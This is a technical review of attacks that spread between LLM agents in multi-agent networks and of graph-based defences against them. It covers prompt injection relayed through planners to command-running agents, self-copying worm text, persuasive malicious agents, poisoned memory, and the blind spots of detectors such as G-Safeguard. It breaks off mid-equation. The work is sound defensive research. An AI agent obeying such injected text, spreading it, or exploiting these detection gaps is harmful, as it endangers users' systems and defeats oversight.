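# Trust and Isolation on the Communication Graph as Defences Against Attacks That Spread Between AI Agents

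## Agent networks and attacks that spread through them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions as well as words. It reads a web page, queries a database or runs a command, then uses the result to choose its next step. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a program into perception, a "brain" (reasoning, memory and planning) and action. Developers often split a large job among several agents, each with its own role and tools, and let them read one another's results. Such a group is called a multi-agent system, or agent network.

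Splitting work among agents creates a security problem because each agent uses what the others send it. Text that corrupts one agent can therefore corrupt others that the attacker never contacted directly. One family of defences estimates how far to trust each agent, then weakens or cuts the communication channels of agents with low trust estimates, or limits what those agents may do.

### One round of messages

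*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools, and an agent network as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes. The pattern of edges is the topology. Among common software frameworks, MetaGPT uses a chain by default, AutoGen a tree and CAMEL a star, according to *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

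In each round, every agent receives the user's question, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the outputs of all agents with an edge into it, then writes a response. Once all agents have responded, the system produces an answer by taking a majority vote, having one agent summarise the responses, or using the last agent's output. Rounds repeat until the agents settle or reach a preset limit.

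Suppose a user asks three agents to read a software project's web page and install the software. The first agent browses the web and writes a summary. The second, a planner, turns the summary into steps. The third runs commands and never sees the web. If an attacker has put a harmful command on the page, phrased as an installation step, the summary includes it, the planner lists it, and the third agent runs it because it came from the planner, as all its orders do. Liang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack in LangManus, an open-source framework. The attack passed from a browsing agent through a supervisor and a planner to a file manager, which deleted a file.

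Such spread is not automatic. The same researchers tested two attacks built for single agents, which succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts on single-agent systems but in none on three multi-agent frameworks. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a misleading click or a wrong output counted as success on the single-agent systems, while the multi-agent tests required a harmful action such as deleting a file. The topology also contributed. In LangManus, the browsing agent took in the malicious instruction, but the agents downstream never received it. An attack designed to pass from agent to agent reached the privileged agent in 40% to 78% of attempts.

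### Three ways to spread

The installation example is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction contained in text it reads as data. In a network, the instruction may remain in the text as each agent restates it to the next, or it may include a command to repeat it, as in the attack described in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024). A filter on one agent checks only one stage of this process. At the browsing agent, it checks a page that reads like installation advice. At the agent that runs commands, it checks a step that looks like the planner's other steps, and by then nothing in the wording shows that the step came from a stranger's web page.

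A false claim can spread without any instruction. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies cascade attacks, in which the attacker controls an agent that argues for a wrong answer in an authoritative tone and refuses to change its position. The agent is not allowed to rewrite the other agents' instructions, change the graph's edges or speak out of turn, and its model reasons no better than theirs. The attack succeeds if the network converges on the attacker's chosen answer or most agents adopt it. A filter has little to detect, because honest agents also sometimes give confident wrong answers with reasons attached.

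The arguing agent need not be malicious. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three honest agents and gave one of them a misleading passage to read. That agent then disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of pairs, against 7% to 39% for agents without the passage. But when they disagreed, the peer switched to the misinformed answer no more often than it switched to any other dissenter's. The false claim spread because the misinformed agent dissented so often, though its place in the speaking order also mattered. Abedini and colleagues stress persuasiveness as well as stubbornness, and their attacker, unlike the misinformed agent, tries to persuade. Still, the debates suggest that repeated dissent by itself can do much to spread a false claim, and only a monitor that watches several agents over several rounds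 can detect the repetition.

The third kind of attack copies itself into memory or files. Many agents keep notes, task lists or configuration files between sessions and reload them at start-up. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) calls these persistent carriers and describes the attack as three events in a fixed order: an agent writes attacker-influenced text into a carrier, the carrier later re-enters the model's context, and the agent then takes a consequential action, such as messaging another agent. Every event falls within the agent's normal permissions, so a rule about who may write to which file doesn't stop the attack. A filter on current messages also misses it, because the malicious message arrived in an earlier session.

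Filters on actions have a different gap, because they would miss agents that pass an attack on without running its harmful command. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these agents "asymptomatic carriers" in *AgentWorm*, which tested self-copying content on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The tests recorded separately whether the content lodged in the victim's configuration, whether its harmful command ran, and whether the victim passed it on. With the model Kimi-K2.5, the content lodged in 65% of trials, the command ran in 48%, and the victim passed the content on in 55%. All three happened in 40%, so in about 15% of trials the agent blocked the command but still infected others.

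### What a graph defence does

Defences on the communication graph repeat the same cycle. They record who sent what to whom, score each agent or edge for how reliable it appears, and act on the score. A defence can lower the trust weight on an edge so that the receiver gives the sender less influence, prune the edge, restrict the suspect's tools, or quarantine the agent. Some designs also readmit an agent once it behaves well again or someone has cleaned its memory. For example, G-Safeguard scores agents with a trained classifier after each round and prunes the suspects' outgoing edges. T-Guard, proposed by Liang and colleagues, uses trust scores to decide which agents may perform risky operations.

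In the installation example, a graph defence that distrusts the browsing agent stops the planner from reading that agent's summary, whatever its wording. But the user's task needs the summary. The defence also acts late. Wang and colleagues concede that the attack has already compromised some agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

A content filter has a narrower task, which is to judge whether a given text is harmful. The usual examples are Llama Guard and WildGuard, two models that classify text going into or out of an LLM. *PropGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested four guard models of this type and found that they reduced attack success but missed contaminated sources upstream and infected agents downstream. A test run by a competitor is weaker evidence than an independent one, but the result has a plausible explanation, since a classifier that receives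 one message has no information about the path behind it. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism of guardrails in general.

Another approach changes the model. Fine-tuning methods such as StruQ train it to keep instructions and data apart, but Lee and Tiwari point out that these work only when the defender can alter the model's weights. Instruction-hierarchy methods, which *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) treats as a separate line of research from topology, distinguish privileged instructions from untrusted text. All of these methods affect what an agent does with a message but don't restrict who may send one. *MAS-Guard* (2026) lists further defences that apply when an agent acts, such as guards on tool calls, and its own method combines checks at each agent with control over the routes between agents.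 Deployed systems will probably mix the types of defence in this way.

### Six agents, three topologies

The effect of topology is easy to calculate for a small network of six agents, A1 to A6. In the chain, A1 writes to A2, A2 to A3, and so on to A6. In the star, A1 is the hub and exchanges messages with five leaves, A2 to A6. In the complete graph, every agent writes to every other. A two-way link counts as two edges.

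| Topology | Edges | Longest route between two agents | Effect of wrongly pruning A3's outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 steps (A1 to A6) | A4, A5 and A6 lose all work done upstream |
| Star | 10 | 2 steps (leaf to leaf) | The network loses one leaf's work |
| Complete graph | 30 | 1 step | The network loses one agent's work; 25 edges remain |

The number of rounds content takes to spread depends on when agents read each other's messages. In the six-agent calculations, agents read what others wrote in the previous round, so content crosses one edge per round. Wang and colleagues instead have agents act in sequence, each waiting for those upstream, so content can travel the whole length of a chain within a single round. A defence that acts only between rounds has five chances to intervene before A1's message reaches A6 under the first convention, and none under the second.

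### Measuring attack and defence

Researchers most often report the attack success rate (ASR), but they do not all define it the same way. Wang and colleagues use the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. This includes honest mistakes, so the rate is above zero before the agents exchange any messages. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, it was 29% at the start. After three rounds, it was 46% without a defence and 27.5% with one. The attack's spread therefore accounts for about 17 of the 46 percentage points.

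By contrast, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) measures the share of user tasks in which the system as a whole does what the attacker wanted. Lee and Tiwari also count whole runs, and for data theft they count a success only if the attack subverts at least three agents with different roles.

These figures can differ widely even when the attack infects the same number of agents. If ten tasks run on the complete graph with A6 malicious, and the attack infects exactly one of the five honest agents in each task, the per-agent ASR is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Counting the malicious agent as well raises it to 20 out of 60, or 33%. If the infected agent is always A1, and A1 writes the final answer, the attacker wins all ten tasks and the per-task ASR is 100%. If the six agents vote instead, the four healthy ones outvote the other two every time, and the per-task ASR is 0%. It is therefore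 impossible to tell from these numbers alone whether a defence with a per-agent ASR of 20% is better or worse than one with a per-task ASR of 50%.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether it includes trials in which the agent never encountered the attacker's content. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) labels these trials separately. If an attack succeeds in three of ten trials but the agent was exposed in only six, the rate is 30% of all trials or 50% of those with exposure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, found thirteen works that compute ASR with differing units and success conditions. It recommends writing "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR" and defining the event being counted.

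Liang and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of adversarial instructions that the defence identifies, and the false positive rate as the share of benign instructions that it wrongly flags. A graph defence may count agents instead of instructions, and a false positive can then mean a false isolation, in which the defence cuts off an honest agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most published evaluations for omitting false positives, and judges a defence that stops 95% of attacks at a 40% false positive rate to be impractical. At that rate, a defence that checks five honest agents after every round wrongly flags two of them per round on average. Over ten rounds it makes fifty judgements about honest agents, so even at a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if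 its errors are independent.

The remaining measure is task accuracy under defence, the share of the user's tasks that the protected network still gets right. It should be measured both during an attack and without one. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a test of agents that call external tools, counts the user tasks completed during an attack. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, also measures performance without an attack, and if the defence is running at the time, the result shows how much its false isolations reduce performance. ASR alone can make a useless defence look good. For example, pruning all thirty edges of the complete graph of six agents stops every attack that travels by message, but it also leaves each agent working alone. *SAIGuard* (2026) reports accuracy and ASR side by side for networks of eight agents, averaged over chain, tree, star and random topologies,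 though such an average can hide poor performance on one of them.

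## How the shape of a network governs the spread

Before any agent writes a message, a defender can tell from the graph which agents a compromised agent can reach and in how many steps, which agents lie on most of the routes, and how much of an agent's input comes from any one sender. Epidemiologists use similar facts about human contacts to decide whom to vaccinate first. Their models partly apply to agent networks, though the simplest one has no fixed graph.

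### Random meetings

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models a population of N agents that chat in pairs. In each round, the system randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with an answerer. The agents handle images as well as text, and each keeps an album of recent images. A questioner picks an image from its album, writes a question about it and sends both to its partner, which stores the image. The attacker plants a doctored image in one agent's album. If the image works as intended, any questioner that has it picks it over the other images in its album and so passes it on.

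Two probabilities describe the spread. An infected questioner infects a healthy answerer with probability β, and an infected agent recovers in any given round with probability γ, for instance because newer images have pushed the doctored one out of its album. Answerers cannot infect questioners. If c is the infected share of the population, a chat produces a new infection with probability βc(1 − c), and there are N/2 chats in a round. The infected share therefore changes in each round by

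βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While c is small, this is close to (β/2 − γ)c, so the infection grows if β is greater than 2γ and otherwise dies out. The factor of 2 appears because an infected agent can infect others only when it is the questioner, which happens in half of the rounds on average. Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% of the agents when β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. If the defender can raise γ to 0.4, the share falls to zero.

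Early in an outbreak, each round multiplies the number of infected agents by roughly the same factor, so the time needed to infect nearly everyone grows with the logarithm of N. An attacker who corrupted agents one at a time would need a number of rounds proportional to N. With β = 1 and γ = 0, Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting nearly all of a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting nearly all of a million. At these values, the infected population grows by half in each early round, so a defence that reacts six rounds late must clean about eleven times as many agents.

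In simulations with 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, one planted image had made about 94% of the agents produce the attacker's harmful text at least once by round 16. For the best-known result, on a million agents, the researchers planted the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation, according to the main text, although a figure caption describes a single infected agent. Starting from one agent and growing by half each round, the infection would have reached fewer than 300,000 agents on average after 31 rounds, so the near-total infection reported by then depended on the larger start.

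A defence is strong enough if it achieves β ≤ 2γ, whether by blocking transmission or by speeding up recovery, but this is hard to do. When Gu and colleagues cut the album from ten images to two, so that agents forgot faster, the share of agents producing harmful text in round 16 fell from 78% to 54% in one setting. The share still passed 90%, about five rounds later than with ten images. Randomly resizing, flipping and compressing the images didn't stop the spread either, although the attackers had prepared their image for those changes. The researchers left designing a practical defence as an open problem. Some of their failed attacks left agents that kept passing the image on but no longer produced the exact harmful text, like the asymptomatic carriers in *AgentWorm*.

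### Self-copying text and shared history

Lee and Tiwari tested how much copying helps a text attack succeed against a chain of agents. They compared it with an injection that lacks the command to repeat the attack. The first agent then passes on the order without that command, so the second has no instruction to continue. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

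Those figures come from a set-up in which all agents share the complete message history. When agents saw only part of the history, from their predecessors, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the attack that doesn't copy itself rarely got past two agents. Sharing the history in effect adds edges to the graph. A chain of six agents has 5 edges, but if each agent reads everything that earlier agents wrote, it has 15. Suppose an agent that reads the attack falls for it 80% of the time. On the plain chain, the attack must succeed five times in a row to get from the first agent to the last, which has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of happening. With a shared history, the last agent reads the first agent's text directly and falls for it at least 80% of the time. A framework designed as a chain can therefore have a much denser graph in practice if its agents share their message history.

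Copying the attack text from agent to agent did not help every attack. Data theft needs several agents to fetch, carry and send the data, and with more than three agents the non-copying version did better by about 8% on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of reproducing the attack text at every step. A defence that looks only for repeated text would miss the more effective, non-copying version.

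They also let 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talk in random pairs, much as in *Agent Smith*. One infected agent took 4.7 turns to infect a population of 10 and about 10.7 turns to infect 50, so five times as many agents took little more than twice as long. The infection spread this way only when the attack text also inflated the importance rating that the agents' memory system used to choose what to recall. Otherwise, the agents stopped recalling the text and the infection died out after three turns. Forgetting acts as recovery here, so inflating the rating lowers the recovery rate γ.

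Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. It keeps every edge in the graph and tries to lower the chance of infection along each one. On its own, it reduced attack success by only 5%. Combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents, it stopped every attack they tried. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but after the researchers adapted their attack to it, 76% of attempts succeeded.

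### The epidemic threshold

Most agent networks have fixed edges, and for these the standard tool is the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible again). An infected agent infects each neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate γ. Here β applies to each edge and not to each chat. The mean-field version treats the agents' states as independent of one another and follows xᵢ, the probability that agent i is infected:

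dxᵢ/dt = β(1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ Aⱼᵢxⱼ − γxᵢ.

A is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge runs from agent j to agent i, and a 0 otherwise. While infections are rare, the factor (1 − xᵢ) is close to 1 and the equations become linear. Their fastest-growing solution has growth rate βL − γ, where L is the largest eigenvalue of A, so the infection dies out when β/γ is below 1/L. If every agent has k neighbours, L equals k; otherwise L lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours.

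*Agent Smith*'s rule is a special case. Under random pairing, an agent questions any particular other agent once every 2(N − 1) rounds on average, so the rate per edge is β/(2(N − 1)). Every agent can meet every other, so L is N − 1. Their product is β/2, so the infection dies out when β/2 is below γ.

For the six-agent networks, with all links running both ways, the values are:

| Topology | L | Infection dies out if β/γ is below | L after removing one agent |
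|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 5 | 0.20 | 4 (any agent) |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0 (hub), 2 (a leaf) |
| Two-way chain | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.41 (A3 or A4), 1.73 (an end) |

Suppose β/γ is 0.6, which is above the threshold in all three networks. In the star, removing the hub ends the infection because the leaves then have no one to pass it to. A defender who removed leaves instead would have to remove three of the five. In the chain, removing one of the middle agents is enough. In the complete graph, all agents are equally connected, and the defender has to remove four of the six. Lowering trust weights is a gentler option. Scaling every weight by the same factor scales L by that factor, so the complete graph falls below the threshold once all its weights are under a third of their original value.

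Removing the hub also ends the work, since no leaf can then use another leaf's results. Immunising the hub is better because it keeps its edges but becomes much harder to infect, for example through a more resistant model, stricter checks on its input or human review. In a larger network, a defender can choose which agent to immunise by recomputing L without each one in turn. A quick estimate of the fall in L is 2Lu², where u is the agent's eigenvector centrality (its entry in the unit-length eigenvector for L). For the hub, u² is 1/2 and the estimate is exact. For a leaf, u² is 1/10 and the estimate of 0.45 is nearly twice the true fall of 0.24, but the estimates still correctly rank the hub above the leaf. Attackers who know the graph can make the same calculation. *Illusion* (2026), which proposes hiding the topology, gives targeted attacks on critical agents as one reason for secrecy.

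The threshold determines whether an infection persists, not how much harm it does along the way. In a one-way chain such as the installation example, L is 0 because no message comes back. Every infection therefore dies out, but it can first pass through each agent once, and running a harmful command once is enough to do damage.

### Where language agents break the model

A malicious agent never recovers. It can keep infecting its neighbours as long as it has outgoing edges, even in a network far below the threshold, so the threshold applies only after the defender has removed or isolated it. The epidemic model also assumes many rounds, but an agent network may finish its task in three. And it gives every edge the same β, although some language models are easier to compromise than others, and a planner's order is more likely to influence an agent than a remark from a fellow debater.

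The assumption that exposures are independent also fails. An agent that hears the same false claim from two neighbours may believe it more than twice as readily, or may notice that both are repeating one source. Honest messages can also cure infected agents, which matters more for the choice of topology. In the SIS model, agents recover at the same rate whoever they talk to, and adding an edge never lowers L, so denser networks are more dangerous by assumption. If honest agents can correct one another, an added edge may carry a correction rather than the infection.

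### NetSafe and the attacker's position

Experiments in *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) show both effects. Six GPT-4o-mini agents answered questions, then revised their answers over ten rounds after reading their neighbours' answers and reasons. One agent was malicious and argued for wrong answers. The experiments measured the average accuracy of the five honest agents on 153 true-or-false facts, 127 common-sense questions and 113 mathematics problems.

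The largest loss came in the network that Yu and colleagues call a star, where accuracy on the factual questions fell from 95.0% to 66.8%, a relative drop of 29.7%. The baseline is the honest agents' accuracy before they exchanged messages, not a run without an attacker. The network was also denser than a pure star. The paper gives its network efficiency, the average of 1 divided by the distance between two agents, as 0.833, whereas a star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667. A wheel, in which the five leaves around the hub also form a ring, has an efficiency of exactly 0.833, and the attacker's reported centrality matches that of the wheel's hub. The well-known 29.7% drop therefore reflects an attacker in the best position of a fairly dense network, and is weak evidence about the effect of a malicious leaf in an ordinary star.

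The same method gives the other networks' positions. The table shows the accuracy Yu and colleagues reported on the factual questions beside three quantities calculated from the graphs.

| Topology and attacker's position | Average steps from attacker to honest agents | Attacker's share of the messages an honest agent reads, on average | L | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, at one end | 3.0 | 10% | 1.80 | 84.2% |
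| Complete graph | 1.0 | 20% | 5.00 | 80.4% |
| Ring | 1.8 | 20% | 2.00 | 78.2% |
| Binary tree, at the root | 1.6 | 17% | 1.90 | 75.0% |
| Wheel, at the hub | 1.0 | 33% | 3.45 | 66.8% |

The complete graph is the second-best network, although L alone would rank it worst. Distance from the attacker is a better predictor. According to the 2024 abstract, networks are safer when the attacker is further away on average, which correctly orders the chain, ring, tree and wheel. A later passage in the same paper states the opposite, but the reason it gives, that the attack takes longer to arrive, fits only the abstract's version. Distance doesn't explain the complete graph's rank either. Its honest agents are all one step from the attacker, as in the wheel, but each also hears from four honest agents rather than two. Correction by honest peers would explain why it is safer than the wheel. Such correction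 seems to work even on the attacker, whose accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points in the second round in the three networks for which the researchers plotted it.

Yu and colleagues also proposed their own measure, the share of shortest routes that use one of the attacker's outgoing edges. Its ranking of the five networks agreed fairly well with measured accuracy on the factual questions (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on the common-sense questions (0.10). Five networks are too few to support any such measure. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) published *NetSafe* in conference proceedings, the abstract no longer mentioned distance.

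The attack and the task mattered at least as much as the graph. On the mathematics problems, the complete graph did best and the tree worst, but the gap was less than three percentage points, compared with seventeen between the best and worst topologies on the factual questions. Attempts to spread stereotypes failed in every topology. In a complete graph where five malicious agents produced harmful content, the one honest agent barely changed its output. Topology made a large difference only for claims that could fool a single model on its own.

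### Why studies disagree on the safest topology

NetSafe's results favour the chain, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found it the weakest of three structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They took six existing agent systems, two for each structure, and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 points in the chains, by 10.5 in the flat systems, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 in the hierarchical ones, where one agent stands above others that exchange messages. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, which does not fit the 5.5. Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchy because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can discard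 a bad one.

The ranking does not isolate the effect of structure, because the systems also differ in size, prompts and roles. One linear and one flat system ran only programming tasks, which suffered most from faults, while both hierarchical systems ran all four kinds of task, which may have made hierarchy look better than it is. The faulty agent's job also varied. In both linear systems it was the programmer, whose code was the product, while in one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters, and a judge also heard the other. Faults higher up did more damage. In MetaGPT, a linear system, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

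Much of the contradiction with NetSafe comes from what the two groups measured. Huang and colleagues scored the system's final output, while Yu and colleagues averaged the honest agents' answers. Suppose A3 is faulty in a one-way chain of six agents and misleads everyone after it. A1 and A2 are still right, so the average over the five honest agents is 40%, but the final output scores 0% because it comes from A6. If the attacker is instead at one end of a two-way chain and fools only its neighbour, the average is 80% and the answer from the far end is right.

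The spread also depends on how much each agent knows for itself. In NetSafe, all agents saw the whole question and could answer it alone, so a chain mainly kept bad advice away from them. In a pipeline, each agent needs the previous one's output, so a longer route gives a fault more agents to mislead, and they have no second source to check it against. *MESA* (2026) supports this. It corrupted single channels in six topologies and measured how often the attack succeeded per edge. In a customer-service task, where each role held different facts, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time in the chain and 10% in the mesh. In a debate, where every agent had the question, the average was 7%. However, a per-edge average understates the mesh's risk, because an attacker who controls a whole agent gets five outgoing edges in a complete graph of six agents and only one in a one-way chain of the same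 size.

Hierarchy also has a weakness when the attacker is the user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to networks of honest agents on six models, including GPT-5.4. On browser tasks with GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful requests. A star whose hub passed the work to one general-purpose agent completed 5%. A star with the same topology but four specialists completed 31%, since each specialist received only a click or a form to fill in and had little reason to refuse. The effects also varied with the model and the environment, and they found no design that was safest in every case.

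NetSafe's main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and those of Huang and colleagues from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the size of their effects is a poor guide to newer models. The dependence on position is likely to last longer, because it follows from which agents read each other's messages. The attacker's position also matters in the opinion model that Abedini and colleagues apply to stubborn agents. A defender can measure the effect of position by making each agent malicious in turn and scoring the output that the user receives. If six agents are otherwise identical and vote on the answer, the defender needs to test only one position in a complete graph and two in a star (the hub and any leaf), but all six in a one-way chain.

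## Detecting compromised agents from their messages and links

The graph shows where a malicious agent would do the most damage, but not which agent is malicious. To find it, a defence has to examine what the agents write. A message that looks harmless alone may look suspicious when compared with what other agents wrote about the same question, or with what its author had just read. Detectors for agent networks rely on such comparisons, and differ mainly in which examples they learn from and when they act.

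### How G-Safeguard scores an agent

G-Safeguard, the design by Wang and colleagues, runs at the end of each round. It first uses an embedding model to map text to vectors (lists of numbers), so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each agent gets a vector that summarises everything it has written so far, and each edge gets one that summarises all the messages sent along it.

A graph neural network then combines these vectors along the edges. It works in layers, and each layer recomputes every agent's vector from the agent's current vector and those of the agents that send it messages:

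hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = COMB(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, eᵢⱼ) : j sends to i}).

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is agent i's vector after layer l, and eᵢⱼ is the vector of the edge between agents i and j. The function ψ adjusts a sender's vector according to the edge, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB merges AGGR's output with the agent's own vector. Training sets the parameters of these functions. All agents share them, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size or shape. After L layers, an agent's vector reflects text from agents up to L steps upstream.

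A toy version with one number per agent shows the benefit. Each agent starts with 1 if it answers B and 0 if it answers A, and a single layer subtracts the average of its senders' numbers from its own. In the complete graph of six agents, if only A6 answers B, A6 ends up with 1 and each of the others with −0.2. The number now reflects how much an agent disagrees with its peers instead of which answer it gave, so it is useful whatever the question. In the one-way chain, A1 receives no messages, so there is no average to subtract and the detector must judge A1 by A1's text alone.

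The last step turns each final vector into the probability that the agent is an attacker:

pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾)).

The function f is a learned score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 2 becomes 88%. The researchers supply the true label of every agent during training, which raises the probabilities of attackers and lowers those of the rest. Wang and colleagues say the compromised set grows as an attack spreads, but they do not say whether an honest agent that adopts the attacker's answer becomes a positive example.

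G-Safeguard then removes the outgoing edges of the agents it has flagged:

Eₜ₊₁ ← Eₜ₊₁ \ {(i, j) : i flagged in round t}.

After pruning, the flagged agent can still read other agents' messages. It can also still vote, so a system that decides by majority must separately exclude its vote. As alternatives to pruning, Wang and colleagues suggest filtering the agent's messages or warning the user.

### One round of exposure

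Pruning takes effect in the round after the flagged agent sends its messages, and it doesn't erase what other agents have already read. In the complete graph, a malicious A6 reaches all five honest agents in that first round. If each has a 30% chance of adopting the attacker's content on first reading it, an average of 1.5 agents adopt it, and the chance that none does is 0.7⁵, or 17%. In the star, a malicious leaf reaches only the hub, but an infected hub writes to the other four leaves in the next round. The detector must then flag the hub as well, because cutting off the leaf no longer stops the spread.

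The published tests largely avoided this exposure because the agents gave an opening answer before they exchanged messages. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the ASR without a defence rose from 29.06% to 38.12% in the first exchange. With G-Safeguard, it rose only from 26.88% to 27.50%, so the detector seems to have identified most attackers from their opening answers, before honest agents had read them. Protection was weaker with LLaMA-3.1-70B, where the ASR with G-Safeguard rose from 25.08% to 32.33%. A pipeline like the one in the installation example has no independent opening round, since each agent starts from another's output. An attacker may also behave well at first and attack later.

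### Where G-Safeguard helped and where it did not

To produce training data, Wang and colleagues generated random graphs with between 20% and 100% of the possible edges, combined them with test questions, and drew 800 samples at random. They assigned some agents in each network to be attackers. All the training conversations came from GPT-4o-mini agents, while the tests covered five models and four topologies (chain, tree, star and random).

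The attacks took three forms. In prompt attacks, malicious agents argued for wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense) and MMLU (exam subjects), or disputed the other agents' answers to GSM8K (school mathematics). In memory attacks, which used the PoisonRAG data set, a malicious agent read false documents and tried to convince the other agents of their claims. In tool attacks, a malicious agent passed on a harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output. For the tool attacks, the researchers chose cases from the InjecAgent benchmark that had failed when used directly against GPT-4o-mini.

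| Topology, model and attack | ASR at the start | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard | Change due to the defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, DeepSeek-V3, CSQA | 24.68% | 74.37% | 29.06% | −45.31 |
| Chain, GPT-4o-mini, CSQA | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% | −18.43 |
| Tree, GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 18.88% | 29.72% | 18.53% | −11.19 |
| Chain, GPT-4o-mini, PoisonRAG | 8.78% | 18.13% | 9.95% | −8.18 |
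| Chain, GPT-4o, GSM8K | 14.16% | 10.83% | 10.00% | −0.83 |
| Chain, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attack | 5.83% | 20.83% | 29.16% | +8.33 |

The changes in the last column are calculated from the raw rates. The paper instead gives a reduction of 33.58 points for the PoisonRAG chain, which repeats the figure from the neighbouring column, and 20.79 points for the MMLU tree. Some tool attacks start at 0%, which suggests that the attack success rate excludes the malicious agents.

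G-Safeguard helped most where the attack spread furthest. In the GPT-4o chain on GSM8K, the attack failed even without a defence. The share of wrong answers fell from 14.16% to 10.83%, so G-Safeguard had almost nothing to prevent. The malicious agents in that test were told only to contradict the others, and a capable model can recheck school arithmetic.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence raised the success rate of tool attacks by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four topologies. The percentages are consistent with about 120 agent responses per figure, so any one increase could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four. Wang and colleagues do not explain the increases. A detector that missed the attackers and isolated honest agents would have this effect, since it would remove honest messages and leave malicious ones.

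The detector transferred well to larger networks. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it without retraining to groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the attack success rate in the third round from 50.77% to 11.54%. They also report that it identified attackers with accuracy mostly above 75% across models, and above 80% when the agents had different roles in the CAMEL framework. Accuracy combines missed attackers and false isolations in one number. If it counts all agents, a detector that flagged nobody in a group of eight with three attackers would score 62.5%.

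### What a prompted attacker teaches a classifier

In the CSQA and MMLU data, malicious agents run on the same model as honest ones and differ only in their system prompt. The malicious agents' prompt says that a given answer is certainly right and instructs them to persuade the others with reasons, without revealing where the answer came from. The honest agents' prompt instructs them to work together on the question. A classifier can reduce its training error by separating the two groups by a wrong answer, a persuasive tone, a refusal to change position or disagreement with neighbours, but none of these features is specific to attackers. The honest but misinformed agents in Becker and colleagues' debates would show several of them, and so would an agent that is right when the rest are wrong. Isolating a misinformed agent may help the group, but it does harm if the isolated agent is the one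 that is right.

The tool attacks are even less subtle, because the malicious agent's prompt identifies it as an attacker and instructs it to extract the hidden instruction and pass it on. The browsing agent in the installation example has no such prompt and writes an ordinary summary that happens to contain a harmful command.

Success on new models and larger graphs does not show that a detector will recognise new kinds of attack, because the same prompts produce the attackers in those tests too. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, both with CSQA questions. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard's AUC was between 60% and 64%, compared with 94% to 96% when its training data included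 memory attacks. Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but poor implementation cannot explain the drop, since their version of G-Safeguard did very well on familiar attacks. The classifier had apparently learned features of prompt attacks, many of which were missing from memory attacks.

### Learning from honest agents only

Miao and colleagues' own detector, BlindGuard, trains on conversations among honest agents and makes its own outliers. It takes an honest agent's text vector xᵢ and adds noise:

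x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α‖xᵢ‖u.

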